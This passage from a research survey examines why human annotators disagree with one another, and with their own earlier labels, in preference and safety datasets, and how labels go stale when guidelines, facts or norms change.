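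Some annotators rated a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although their task was to judge the chatbot's response. Oesterling and colleagues call this an operational failure, which better training could fix. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions did not clearly cover either case, so the team classes these as policy ambiguities. They use a third category, value pluralism, for differences in what people consider harmful, and look for it by comparing demographic groups.

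This method recovers a rule that fits an annotator's labels, but researchers still have to interpret the rule. An annotator who misunderstood the task and one who believes that a friendly reply to a hateful user is itself unsafe could give labels that fit the same rule.

How annotators read may also help explain why they disagree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of reading behaviour in preference tasks, suggests flagging annotators who reread repeatedly as possibly unsure and those who read abnormally fast as possibly careless. If someone reads both responses at a normal pace and still disagrees with the majority, the disagreement is less likely to be a slip, though they may have misunderstood the task.

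### The case for keeping minority labels

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) sets out the perspectivists' argument that developers should stop treating disagreement as a defect. A majority vote always removes the labels of people who hold the less popular opinion, and so moves the result further from what the population thinks. An annotator far from the average is "biased" in the statistical sense, which developers can easily mistake for prejudice or incompetence. But a member of a group that a post insults may know more about the insult than the other annotators do, in which case the average is the prejudiced judgment. On this view, life experience is a kind of expertise, and a vote that gives everyone equal weight ignores it.

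When a developer keeps only the majority label for each pair, collecting more labels per pair hides more of the disagreement. Suppose 30% of annotators hold a minority view on some type of question. With three randomly chosen annotators per pair, the minority view becomes the final label about 22% of the time. With five annotators this falls to about 16%, and with fifteen to about 5%, so the dataset looks nearly unanimous even though annotators are split 70 to 30.

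Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in the DICES data had distinct rules that marked some conversations unsafe that the overall majority had called safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn that these groups saw harm in those conversations.

Xu and colleagues go further and argue that developers should preserve variation as an expression of human pluralism, whether or not it improves a model's performance. They accept that some settings require a single decision, and compare these to a court, which issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions so that later judges can use them.

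Perspectivists also acknowledge problems with their approach. Demographic groups explain only part of the disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues cite one study of hate speech in which age, gender, education and sexual orientation did not predict annotators' labels well, and another in which race did but gender and education did not. Opinions about whether toxic content online is a problem helped greatly to predict labels. Keeping every label also makes quality control harder, because the developer keeps accidental errors too and can no longer use low agreement to find careless annotators.

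### NUTMEG: a separate answer for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, address this problem of quality with a statistical model. Older models of the same family assume that each item has one true label, and that annotators who often depart from it are unreliable. NUTMEG assumes one true label per group. If T_ik is the answer of group k to item i, then annotator j from that group gives the label a with probability

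P(a) = θ_j · 1[a = T_ik] + (1 − θ_j) · ξ_j(a).

Here θ_j is the annotator's competence, the share of items on which they deliberately give their group's answer. The term 1[a = T_ik] equals 1 if a is the group's answer and 0 otherwise. On the remaining items the annotator is "spamming", a term that also covers honest mistakes, and picks according to personal habits ξ_j. The software estimates all these quantities together from the labels and the annotators' group memberships.

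Suppose every annotator has a competence of 0.8, meaning they pay attention 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of two answers at random, so each gives the intended answer 90% of the time. Three annotators from a majority group prefer the careful answer about painkillers, and two from a minority group prefer the refusal. If there is a single true label and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the odds for the careful answer are (0.9³ × 0.1²) to (0.1³ × 0.9²), or 9 to 1, and the two dissenters look careless. If each group has its own answer, the odds that the minority group prefers the refusal are 0.9² to 0.1², or 81 to 1. With only one minority annotator, those odds would be 9 to 1, so a single careless click could easily be mistaken for the whole group's view.

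Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, one-fifth of them in the minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers even when the groups often disagreed, while the older methods recovered fewer as disagreement increased. Its estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used model with one true label per item. In a further simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on a group that made up 30% of the annotators, but a group of 10% would have needed more than 15.

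These simulations share the model's assumptions, including that everyone in a group holds the same view, so good results are unsurprising. Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained small language models on ratings of politeness and offensiveness from annotators of known age, gender, race and education. Models trained on politeness ratings cleaned with NUTMEG predicted each group's answers better than models trained on ratings cleaned with MACE, majority votes or the original labels. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. The team suspects that many of the offensiveness examples were highly subjective for everyone, so the groups did not differ systematically.

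If a group contains people with different views, NUTMEG has to treat some of their honest labels as spam, so the choice of groups matters a great deal. Ivey and colleagues suggest forming groups based on annotators' behaviour instead of their demographics, but they did not test this.

### Different readings of the same word

Some apparent conflicts of values come from the wording of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who take "helpful" to mean either informative or emotionally supportive, and they add a third reading, that the user can act on the response. If annotators have different values, it may make sense to adapt the model to different users. If they have only read the question differently, the developer should ask a clearer one. Repeating the question does not distinguish these cases, because annotators can keep reading it the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues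 recommend interviewing annotators or testing whether groups respond differently to particular items.

Written explanations can show that annotators who disagree were answering different questions. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, collected labels and reasons from at least ten people for each of 122 items. In one item, the text says that most pundits side with a commentator who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The statement to judge is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. Some annotators judged whether his following was large, and others judged whether the stance was the reason for it. Annotators focused on different questions in this way in 28 of the items. Plain misreadings were rarer, with six responses on three items.

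People can also understand a text in the same way and still choose different labels. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations from this dataset into types of reasoning. In one example, two annotators both point out that the text does not mention something, but one chooses "neutral" and the other "contradiction". When four annotators split evenly between two labels, the overlap in their types of reasoning was 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the 0.62 when all four chose one label. The gap was wider in the dataset by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, at 0.56 against 0.76. Clearer label definitions might settle some of these cases.

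The difference between readings of "helpful" can sometimes be measured. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) compared the plans that people preferred for solving mathematics and trivia questions with the plans that helped users answer accurately and quickly, and found that preferences were a poor guide to which plans helped. Two annotators with the same values can therefore disagree often if one takes "helpful" to mean "I like this plan" and the other takes it to mean "this plan will get me the answer".

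But clarifying a word usually means making a choice about values. Oesterling and colleagues cite a policy that asks a model to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any more precise version would favour some people's understanding of those ideals over others'. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, notes that an ambiguous text can divide people along group lines. An annotator may read "helpful" as "supportive" because they think people most need support.

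A clearer question can also hide a disagreement without resolving it. The 20 people who followed Röttger and colleagues' detailed guideline agreed on 94% of their labels, but we have no reason to think that their own views of the posts differed from those of the 20 who gave personal opinions. This agreement may be enough for developers who need a consistent model, but it doesn't show that their annotators, let alone their users, share a view.

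### Why one round of labels cannot show whether a disagreement will last

Disagreement is persistent only if it continues over time, even when annotators are careful and have the same information. A developer can test the effects of care and shared information in a single round by having annotators check their work and showing them one another's reasons. Testing whether the disagreement lasts requires a second round.

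Suppose 70% of annotators now prefer the careful answer about painkillers. This may be a stable division of opinion, in which case the figure was about 70% two years ago and will be about 70% in two years. Or a new norm may be spreading, so that the share who have adopted it follows an S-shaped curve such as

q(t) = σ(0.85 + t),

where t is the number of years from now and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. This gives 24% two years ago, 70% today and 95% two years from now. The labels collected today would be identical in both cases. But if the norm is spreading, most of the 30% who prefer the refusal will soon change their minds, and a developer who carefully preserves their labels as a minority perspective will be preserving labels that are about to become stale.

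A difference between groups is not enough to show that a disagreement will persist. Oesterling and colleagues found a conversation in which a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. These ratings could reflect a permanent difference between generations, people becoming more tolerant of such replies as they age, or a stricter norm that reached younger people first.

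Developers can create the same pattern themselves. Ouyang and colleagues changed their guideline during labelling, and in a larger project some teams may hear of a change weeks before others. During those weeks, annotators on different teams will give different labels while following the instructions they have received. NUTMEG has no variable for time, so if the groups in the model happened to match the teams, its output would show two valid but conflicting views instead of an old rule and a new one.

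Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time as one sign of a genuine preference, but checking it requires knowing who gave each label. Plank urges dataset creators to publish annotator identifiers and dates where they responsibly can. Without the identifiers, a second round of labeling shows only whether the totals have changed, and many annotators may have switched sides even if the split stays at 70 to 30.

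## How often people reverse their own labels

Annotators who label the same items twice change some of their answers, even when the guideline and their values haven't changed. A label that the same person would often reverse in this way is an unstable answer. When annotators disagree with their old labels, developers need to know how many such reversals to expect before they conclude that a norm has changed.

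Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, counted how often annotators reversed their own hate speech labels. They recruited 30 German speakers who were fluent in English and showed each of them 96 short texts, half in each language. The instructions defined hateful speech, gave one example of each label, and left the rest to the annotator's judgment. 28 of the annotators labelled the texts again two to eight weeks later, with half of the texts in the other language. Each round also included four obvious cases of hate speech as attention checks, and the results cover the 22 annotators who got all of these right.

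On average, these annotators repeated their own label for a text 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Switching languages did not make them less consistent. They repeated 76.9% of their labels when the language changed and 72.3% when it did not. The majority label stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts.

Individual annotators repeated between 20.0% and 91.6% of their labels. Random guessing between two labels would match about half the time, so it does not explain the 20%. The annotator with that score may have called most texts hateful in one round and very few in the other, which would also explain how they passed the attention checks. Without this person, the average rises to about 77%. Abercrombie and colleagues know of one comparable figure, from a project on abusive language in which closely supervised experts repeated their own labels with a kappa of 0.89. The reversal rate therefore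 seems to depend a good deal on who labels the texts and how much guidance they get.

### How many reversals to expect when no view has changed

A reversal rate of 25.5% may sound like evidence that people changed their minds, but ordinary inconsistency can produce it. Suppose an annotator has a settled view of every item, and each label departs from that view with probability e, because of a slip, a mood or a passing thought. The two labels for an item differ if exactly one of them departs from the view:

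P(the two labels differ) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

Setting this equal to 0.255 gives

e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × 0.255)) / 2 = (1 − 0.7) / 2 = 0.15.

Annotators who never changed their minds but labelled against their own views 15% of the time would reverse 25.5% of their labels. (The equation has a second solution, 85%, but that would mean people usually labelled against their own views.) Either label can be the one that goes against the annotator's view, so the reversal rate is nearly twice e, and a reversal does not show which label it was.

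The calculation assumes that departures in the two rounds are independent. If annotators remember their first answer and repeat it, or misread a text the same way twice, they will reverse fewer labels, and the true e will be higher than 15%. Abercrombie and colleagues waited at least two weeks partly to limit the effect of memory, and they note that most studies of self-agreement repeat the items within a single session.

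A second assumption is that e is the same for every annotator and every text. If it varies, 15% is the lowest average that fits the data. In an extreme case, annotators might always repeat their label for 49% of the texts and toss a coin for the other 51%. They would still reverse 25.5% of their labels, but e would be zero for the first group of texts and one half for the second, with an average of 25.5%. A third round would not distinguish this case from a uniform e of 15%, because annotators would give three identical answers for 62% of the texts in both cases. After ten rounds, they would have given ten identical answers for about 20% of the texts with a uniform e, compared with 49% in the coin-toss case.

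The majority vote gives some evidence against the simplest version, in which everyone also shares the same settled view. If all 22 annotators shared one view and each departed from it 15% of the time, at least half would depart from it on the same text only about once in 10,000 texts. But the majority label changed on 11.6% of the texts. Annotators must have been almost evenly divided on many of these, so a few reversals tipped the vote. This fits their low average agreement with one another, 64.2%. More votes make a label steadier where people mostly agree, but help much less where they are split.

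The baseline also affects how we should read a higher reversal rate. Let b be the rate expected from inconsistency alone, and d the share of items on which people's settled views have switched. On those items, the two labels differ unless exactly one of them departs from the view held at the time, so

observed rate = (1 − d)·b + d·(1 − b), and therefore d = (observed rate − b) / (1 − 2b).

With the baseline reversal rate b at 25.5%, a real change of view on 10% of the items raises the reversal rate only to 30.4%. A developer who ignored the baseline would conclude that views had changed on about 30% of the items, three times the true figure. Simply subtracting the baseline would give an estimate of about 5%, which is half the true figure.

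### Which answers people change

Two studies of kidney allocation repeated the same questions often enough to show where people reverse their answers. Participants saw descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) is the earlier and smaller of the two studies. Its main analysis covers 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons per session. Six of these comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the three repeated comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided participants. A single e for all items therefore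 describes this data poorly.

Misclicks do not seem to explain many of these changes. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney and offered a button to go back, which people used in under 2% of trials. Haste does not obviously explain them either. On the three divisive comparisons, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 6 seconds when they gave it. They were also less consistent when a Bradley-Terry model of their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. This suggests that people mostly changed their answers on close calls that they had thought about.

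Some developers use repeated items to find careless workers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes tying annotators' contracts to how often they repeat their own labels, on the grounds that a fully committed annotator should be highly consistent. But an annotator who weighs a difficult pair carefully may score worse on this measure than one who always picks the longer response.

### Kidney choices over five sessions

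*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version of the kidney study. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three of the five planned sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days. The patients now differed on up to eight features, including expected years of life gained, number of children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes.

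Each session again had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest of these, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

The researchers measured two kinds of stability. Response stability concerns the six repeated comparisons:

response stability = times the person gave their usual answer / times they saw the comparison.

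Someone who chose patient A in eight out of ten showings would score 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. These rates are comparable to e, not to the share of reversals between two rounds. If everyone departed at the same rate, two answers would differ about 11% of the time at a rate of 6%, and 32% of the time at a rate of 20%. The hate speech result, with an e of 15%, falls within the 6% to 20% range.

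The measure makes people look somewhat more stable than they are, because the researchers could identify each person's usual answer only after seeing all the answers. Someone who chose six answers by tossing a coin would give the more common one 66% of the time on average, and so would appear to depart from a usual answer 34% of the time, despite not having one.

People were less stable on comparisons that were close by their own standards, as in the earlier study. They were also less stable if they considered more features or took longer to respond.

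Model stability concerns how a person weighs the features. For each person and session, the team trained a simple statistical model on that session's 60 answers. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices in 10,000 random comparisons and measured how often the predictions matched, correcting for chance as kappa does. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

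Two models trained on the same person's answers from different sessions will differ somewhat even if the person never changes how they decide. Boerstler and colleagues measured this by replacing people's answers with those of a fixed rule. Models trained on different sessions of the rule's answers agreed about 89% of the time, compared with 80% to 83% for real people. In that study, more than half of the disagreement between a person's models would therefore have appeared even if the person had decided the same way throughout.

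Keswani and colleagues divided the participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Models from different sessions | People | How their decisions developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features, and relied more on the most important ones over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then narrowed down in the same way |
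| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with much the same weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and changed their weights considerably |

The group sizes show that the two kinds of instability usually go together, but not how common instability is, because a split at the median always puts about half the people on the unstable side. The third group is perhaps the most interesting for preference labels, because these people changed their answers even though their way of deciding hardly changed. If someone weighs many features, more of their comparisons may be near ties.

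Less stable people were harder to predict. When the team trained a Bradley-Terry neural network on each person's choices and tested it on held-out choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The difference was only 5 points with a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but this model did worse than the individual ones for every group.

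For the group that was unstable on both measures, a network trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. The increase was clear for three of the four training sessions the team tried. If these people's answers had only varied randomly around fixed weights, the error rate would have been high but steady. The rise suggests that something about their decisions changed within a few days.

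Keswani and colleagues could not establish what had shifted, or whether the change was for the better. The first two groups came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, in which case their early answers are a better guide to what they value. Or they may have started out unsure, as people facing an unfamiliar question often do, and worked out their priorities as they went, in which case the later answers are better. The recorded choices would look the same either way. People in the other two groups may not have formed a view yet, or may think that a transplant decision calls for weighing everything afresh each time.

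The study collected little information about participants' reasons that could settle this. The team asked only those who finished all five sessions to describe their strategy, and only at the end, so there is no earlier description to compare. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and that researchers should also collect people's reasons. Even with those reasons, someone would still have to decide which of two preferences should count.

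### Answers with no settled view behind them

The baseline calculation assumed that annotators have settled views. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many do not, and distinguish two cases. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. They cite 1960s research in which people asked the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers on several issues. A constructed preference is an opinion someone forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

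Constructed preferences and non-attitudes both produce unstable answers, but a constructed preference contains some information. If an annotator would prefer response A in 75% of circumstances, they have a weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer could reasonably train on this. The annotator would still reverse the label 37.5% of the time if asked again. A non-attitude contains no preference to learn, so training on it adds noise or, worse, teaches the model whatever irrelevant feature swayed the annotator.

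The team searched PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where the same person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
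| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Careless or confused rating | 4 | A response that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | Agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63, 85 |

These proportions are weak evidence about preference data in general. The team selected the cases because they were inconsistent, so the table cannot show how often people are inconsistent. The team also assigned the causes by judgment, partly on the basis of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content, which helps explain why all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes. A changed score is also not necessarily a reversed preference, since someone who scores everything 30 points lower on a bad day may still rank the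 responses in the same order.

The team's second dataset, PluriHarms, shows how much wording can matter. In it, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts, judging that the two prompts in each pair meant the same thing. A person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate the boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

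Some of these differences may reflect real differences in meaning, since whether two prompts are equivalent is debatable. Four other pairs avoid this problem because one prompt was clearly worse than the other. In 7.9% of cases, people rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a more graphic version in which the abuse continues for days.

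The PluriHarms results concern wording, not the passage of time, but if a developer rewords a question before repeating an old labelling task, some annotators will change their answers for that reason alone. Developers can't easily avoid hiring these annotators, because demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. Removing inconsistent annotators afterwards shifts the overall results.

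People may also fail to notice when a label is not the one they gave. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, 50 people compared pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. People noticed 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen a response that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. When they were shown the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate".

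The experiment does not show how many people would have chosen differently if asked again. Participants saw only one response on the explanation page, so they could not compare it with the other. Some may have noticed the swap without mentioning it, and some gave reasons that fitted their original choice. But the result weakens one way of checking old labels, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues used in their study of labelling errors. They counted a label as sound if the annotator still accepted their own explanation for it. People who can sincerely defend a choice they never made may also defend an old label that was a slip or a guess.

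### A retest with preference labels

The studies so far used hate speech, fictional patients and numerical scores. A small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to the labels developers train on. The paper examines whether people prefer chatbot responses that draw on their personal information. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

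They preferred the same response again in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%). They did so in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had originally called that response "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The second rate is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

If the other 24 answers were all reversals, the baseline formula gives an e of 20%. That is probably a little high, because people could also answer "about the same", and some of the 24 may have been ties. The sample is also very small, so even if all 75 judgments were independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Still, the conditions favoured consistency, because the participants had asked the questions themselves and the researchers had chosen pairs whose responses differed substantially.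 A contractor who compares two similar answers to a stranger's question has less reason to hold a firm preference.

### Practice, fatigue and changing standards

If a person's labels only vary around a settled view, changes in one direction should be about as common as changes in the other, because the first label is as likely as the second to differ from that view. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, two annotators each unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. The first gave the same label both times for 61 items (76%), and the second did so for 67 (84%). The first annotator's changes to and from "annoying" were about equally common in each direction, with three labels changed to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else.

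The second annotator's repeats included too few such changes to show a pattern, but their other labels suggest that their standard changed. They called 5.6% of the recent papers' items annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a later batch, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch.

Changes can also be improvements. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 people who looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept 65% of their original technique labels. Self-agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44.

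Many of the changes were systematic. Annotators used the label "liking" 25% less often in the final round and "labeling", a more specific technique, 46% more often. The most common change was from "liking" to "labeling". Annotators seem to have begun with a broad impression and learned to tell similar techniques apart. They also worked faster and were more confident.

Models scored slightly higher with the later labels than with the earlier ones. When the researchers gave the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 thirty labelled dialogues as examples, it scored 0.536 on the main set of dialogues with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. A small Llama model trained on the later labels scored less than 0.01 higher than one trained on the earlier labels. The same 25 people had labelled the main set in the middle of the project, so the higher scores mean that the later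 labels were closer to the group's labels from that period. The labels may have become more accurate, or the group may have settled into shared habits. Some changes may also reflect clearer instructions, because the team held a session after the first round to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings.

The evidence of improvement is stronger for the psychologists and communication experts than for the parents, teachers and teenagers. The experts agreed with one another a little more in the final round, while the others did not. The experts were also more self-consistent (0.51 compared with 0.39). Self-consistency therefore seems to partly reflect skill, even though some of the experts' reversals were probably corrections.

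Long projects can have the opposite effect. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through a series of batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. For two of the annotators, long runs became more common from the fifth batch onwards, when agreement also fell most steeply. The study takes this as a sign that they had begun to label on autopilot. If an annotator labelled the same pair in the first batch and again in the seventh, the earlier label might well be the better one.

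Reversals can also look larger than they are if researchers repeat only the disputed items. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, including many on which their first scores had been far apart. Their second scores agreed with each other better than either annotator's second scores agreed with their own first ones. The annotators may have developed a shared standard. But when two scores are very far apart, at least one is often unusual for the person who gave it, and a second score will tend to be closer to that person's normal one even if their standard hasn't changed.

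Developers face the same problem if they ask annotators again only about labels that conflict with current judgment. Suppose annotators' settled views match today's guideline on every pair, but their labels depart from those views 15% of the time. Every label that conflicts with the guideline would then also conflict with the annotator's own view, so annotators asked again about only those pairs would reverse 85% of their labels. This would look like a widespread change of opinion, although nobody had changed their mind. Developers can avoid this error by also asking again about a random sample of labels that agree with current judgment.

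### From months to years

The intervals in these studies range from a few days to a few months, but the preference labels that developers want to reuse may be several years old. It is unclear whether the reversal rate keeps rising over years. Abercrombie and colleagues saw no further decline in self-agreement between two and eight weeks, but they had only 22 annotators and tested each at only one interval.

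The longest interval between labelings is ten months, in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026). One expert reader divided each of three Sumerian myths into segments and gave every segment one of seven functions in the story, such as "negotiation" or "return". The reader did this three times per myth, five weeks to ten months apart. They placed the boundaries fairly consistently, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the functions were only 0.17 to 0.29. The reader had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the low agreement on functions.

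The reader's interpretation changed less than the low figures suggest. In two of the myths, the reader often went through much the same sequence of functions but started one of them a step earlier or later, which kappa counts simply as disagreement. The study also can't separate the effect of time from the difficulty of the task, because it doesn't include a retest after a few days. Shvets cites earlier research in which people divided events in similar places more than a year later, but they were judging where events begin and end, not which of two things is better.

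If the rate at which people reverse their own labels levels off within a few weeks, a short retest gives a usable baseline for labels of any age, and a higher rate after several years is evidence that views have changed. If inconsistency alone keeps pushing the rate up, a baseline measured after two weeks is too low for old labels, and developers who rely on it will mistake some of that inconsistency for a change in norms. The hate speech results favour the first possibility, but only up to eight weeks.

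## Stale labels: right by an earlier norm

The set A of labels that a careful annotator could give has so far depended on two things, the guideline G and the available information I. It also depends on a third, because many guidelines defer to somebody's views. "Choose the response you prefer" defers to the annotator, and "avoid wording that users would find offensive" defers to users. If V stands for those views, a label y on a pair x from time t is stale if

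y is in A(x; G_t, I_t, V_t) but not in A(x; G_now, I_now, V_now).

A label can go stale in four ways: the developer rewrites the guideline, a fact expires, a population's norms shift, or an annotator changes their mind on reflection. To find out which change matters for a given label, a developer can undo each change on its own and check whether the label becomes right again. If it does when only the guideline is reverted, the revision explains why the label went stale. Sometimes undoing any single change isn't enough, because two changes would each have made the label wrong.

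### When the developer rewrites the guideline

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that human safety data can become outdated as guidelines change along with models' abilities and users' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, a change in safety policy might make existing feedback obsolete and require new data. The policy can even change before labelling starts. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that her team spent a lot of time discussing a policy's nuances and "by the end, the policy may have already evolved".

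To solve this, the team had a language model check each response against short statements, such as "contains a short apology", and turned the results into a reward. When the policy changes, researchers can edit the rules without collecting all the labels again.

Those rules also show how a label can go stale. For a request that the model should firmly refuse, the ideal response was a brief apology and a statement that it could not help. Anything further counted against the response, such as the paper's example, "However, you might find this information useful". A year later, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) described how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to say more when it refuses, by giving a brief reason and offering constructive alternatives. An annotator who ranked the curt refusal first in 2024 would have followed the rules, but the same ranking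 would be wrong under the newer approach. Mu and colleagues wrote simplified policies for their experiments, so the comparison does not show how many of OpenAI's real labels went stale.

OpenAI also changed its policy on when to refuse. Under the old policy on illicit behaviour, the decision depended on the prompt, and the model refused if the user seemed to want advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, it depends on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about car thieves' most effective strategies can now receive a broad overview of commonly known methods. The training reward for a response is

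r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. With invented scores, three answers to the car theft question might compare as follows.

| Response | Safety s | Helpfulness h | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt refusal | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Broad overview of known methods | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the new policy, an old label that prefers the refusal to the overview is stale, but one on the same prompt that prefers the refusal to the instructions is still right. Discarding every label on a prompt the policy affects will therefore lose some good ones.

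The revision made the rules stricter for some requests as well as more permissive for others. One of Yuan and colleagues' prompts, phrased like a technical exercise, asks for the current, wiring and battery needed to ignite a firework compound from 25 metres away. OpenAI's earlier o3 model, trained to either refuse or comply, gave the full calculation. GPT-5 withheld the figures and recommended the manufacturer's data and a licensed pyrotechnician. An annotator who judged this request innocent under the old policy should have preferred the full answer. That label is now stale too, but a search only for outdated refusals would miss it.

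Other developers and researchers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives where they once only refused.

Mu and colleagues provide some evidence of how outdated labels affect a model. The model they trained on old safety data refused too many harmless requests. Adding the rule-based reward cut these refusals by 10% and also made the model safer. But the team did not describe how the policy had changed since annotators labeled the old data, so we cannot tell how much of the problem came from stale labels. The team's first model trained on newly collected human data refused every harmless request in the test set, because too few training examples ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. A model that refuses too much may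 therefore have learned from stale labels or from an unbalanced set of current ones.

Labels outside chatbot training can also go stale. Meta relaxed its hate-speech rules in January 2025, so some posts that moderators correctly marked as violations in 2024 would be allowed today.

Stale labels are harder to date when the guideline relies on judgment. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points to the document's contrast between clear rules, which are predictable, and judgment, which can adapt to new situations. A developer can look up when it changed a rule, but if reviewers gradually come to understand "good judgment" differently, the standard changes without any edit to the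 text, so there is no revision date to look up.

### When a fact expires

A label that depends on a fact can go stale without any change in values. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this in five popular sets of factual questions that developers use to test language models. They picked out the questions whose answers change over time, searched Wikipedia and the web for current answers, and then tested eight models. If y_i is the recorded answer to question i, y*_i the current answer and ŷ_i the model's answer, their two main measures are

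drift score = share of questions where y_i ≠ y*_i,

misleading rate = share of questions where ŷ_i = y*_i but ŷ_i ≠ y_i.

The misleading rate is how often the benchmark marks an up-to-date answer wrong. Both measures are shares of the time-sensitive questions only, and the drift scores are as of July 2025.

| Benchmark | Released | Drift score | Misleading rate across eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
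| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37.05% | 9.16% to 19.92% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 63.78% | 7.56% to 17.11% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 24.19% | 9.52% to 24.06% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 36.88% | 8.13% to 23.13% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28.26% | 10.51% to 22.46% |

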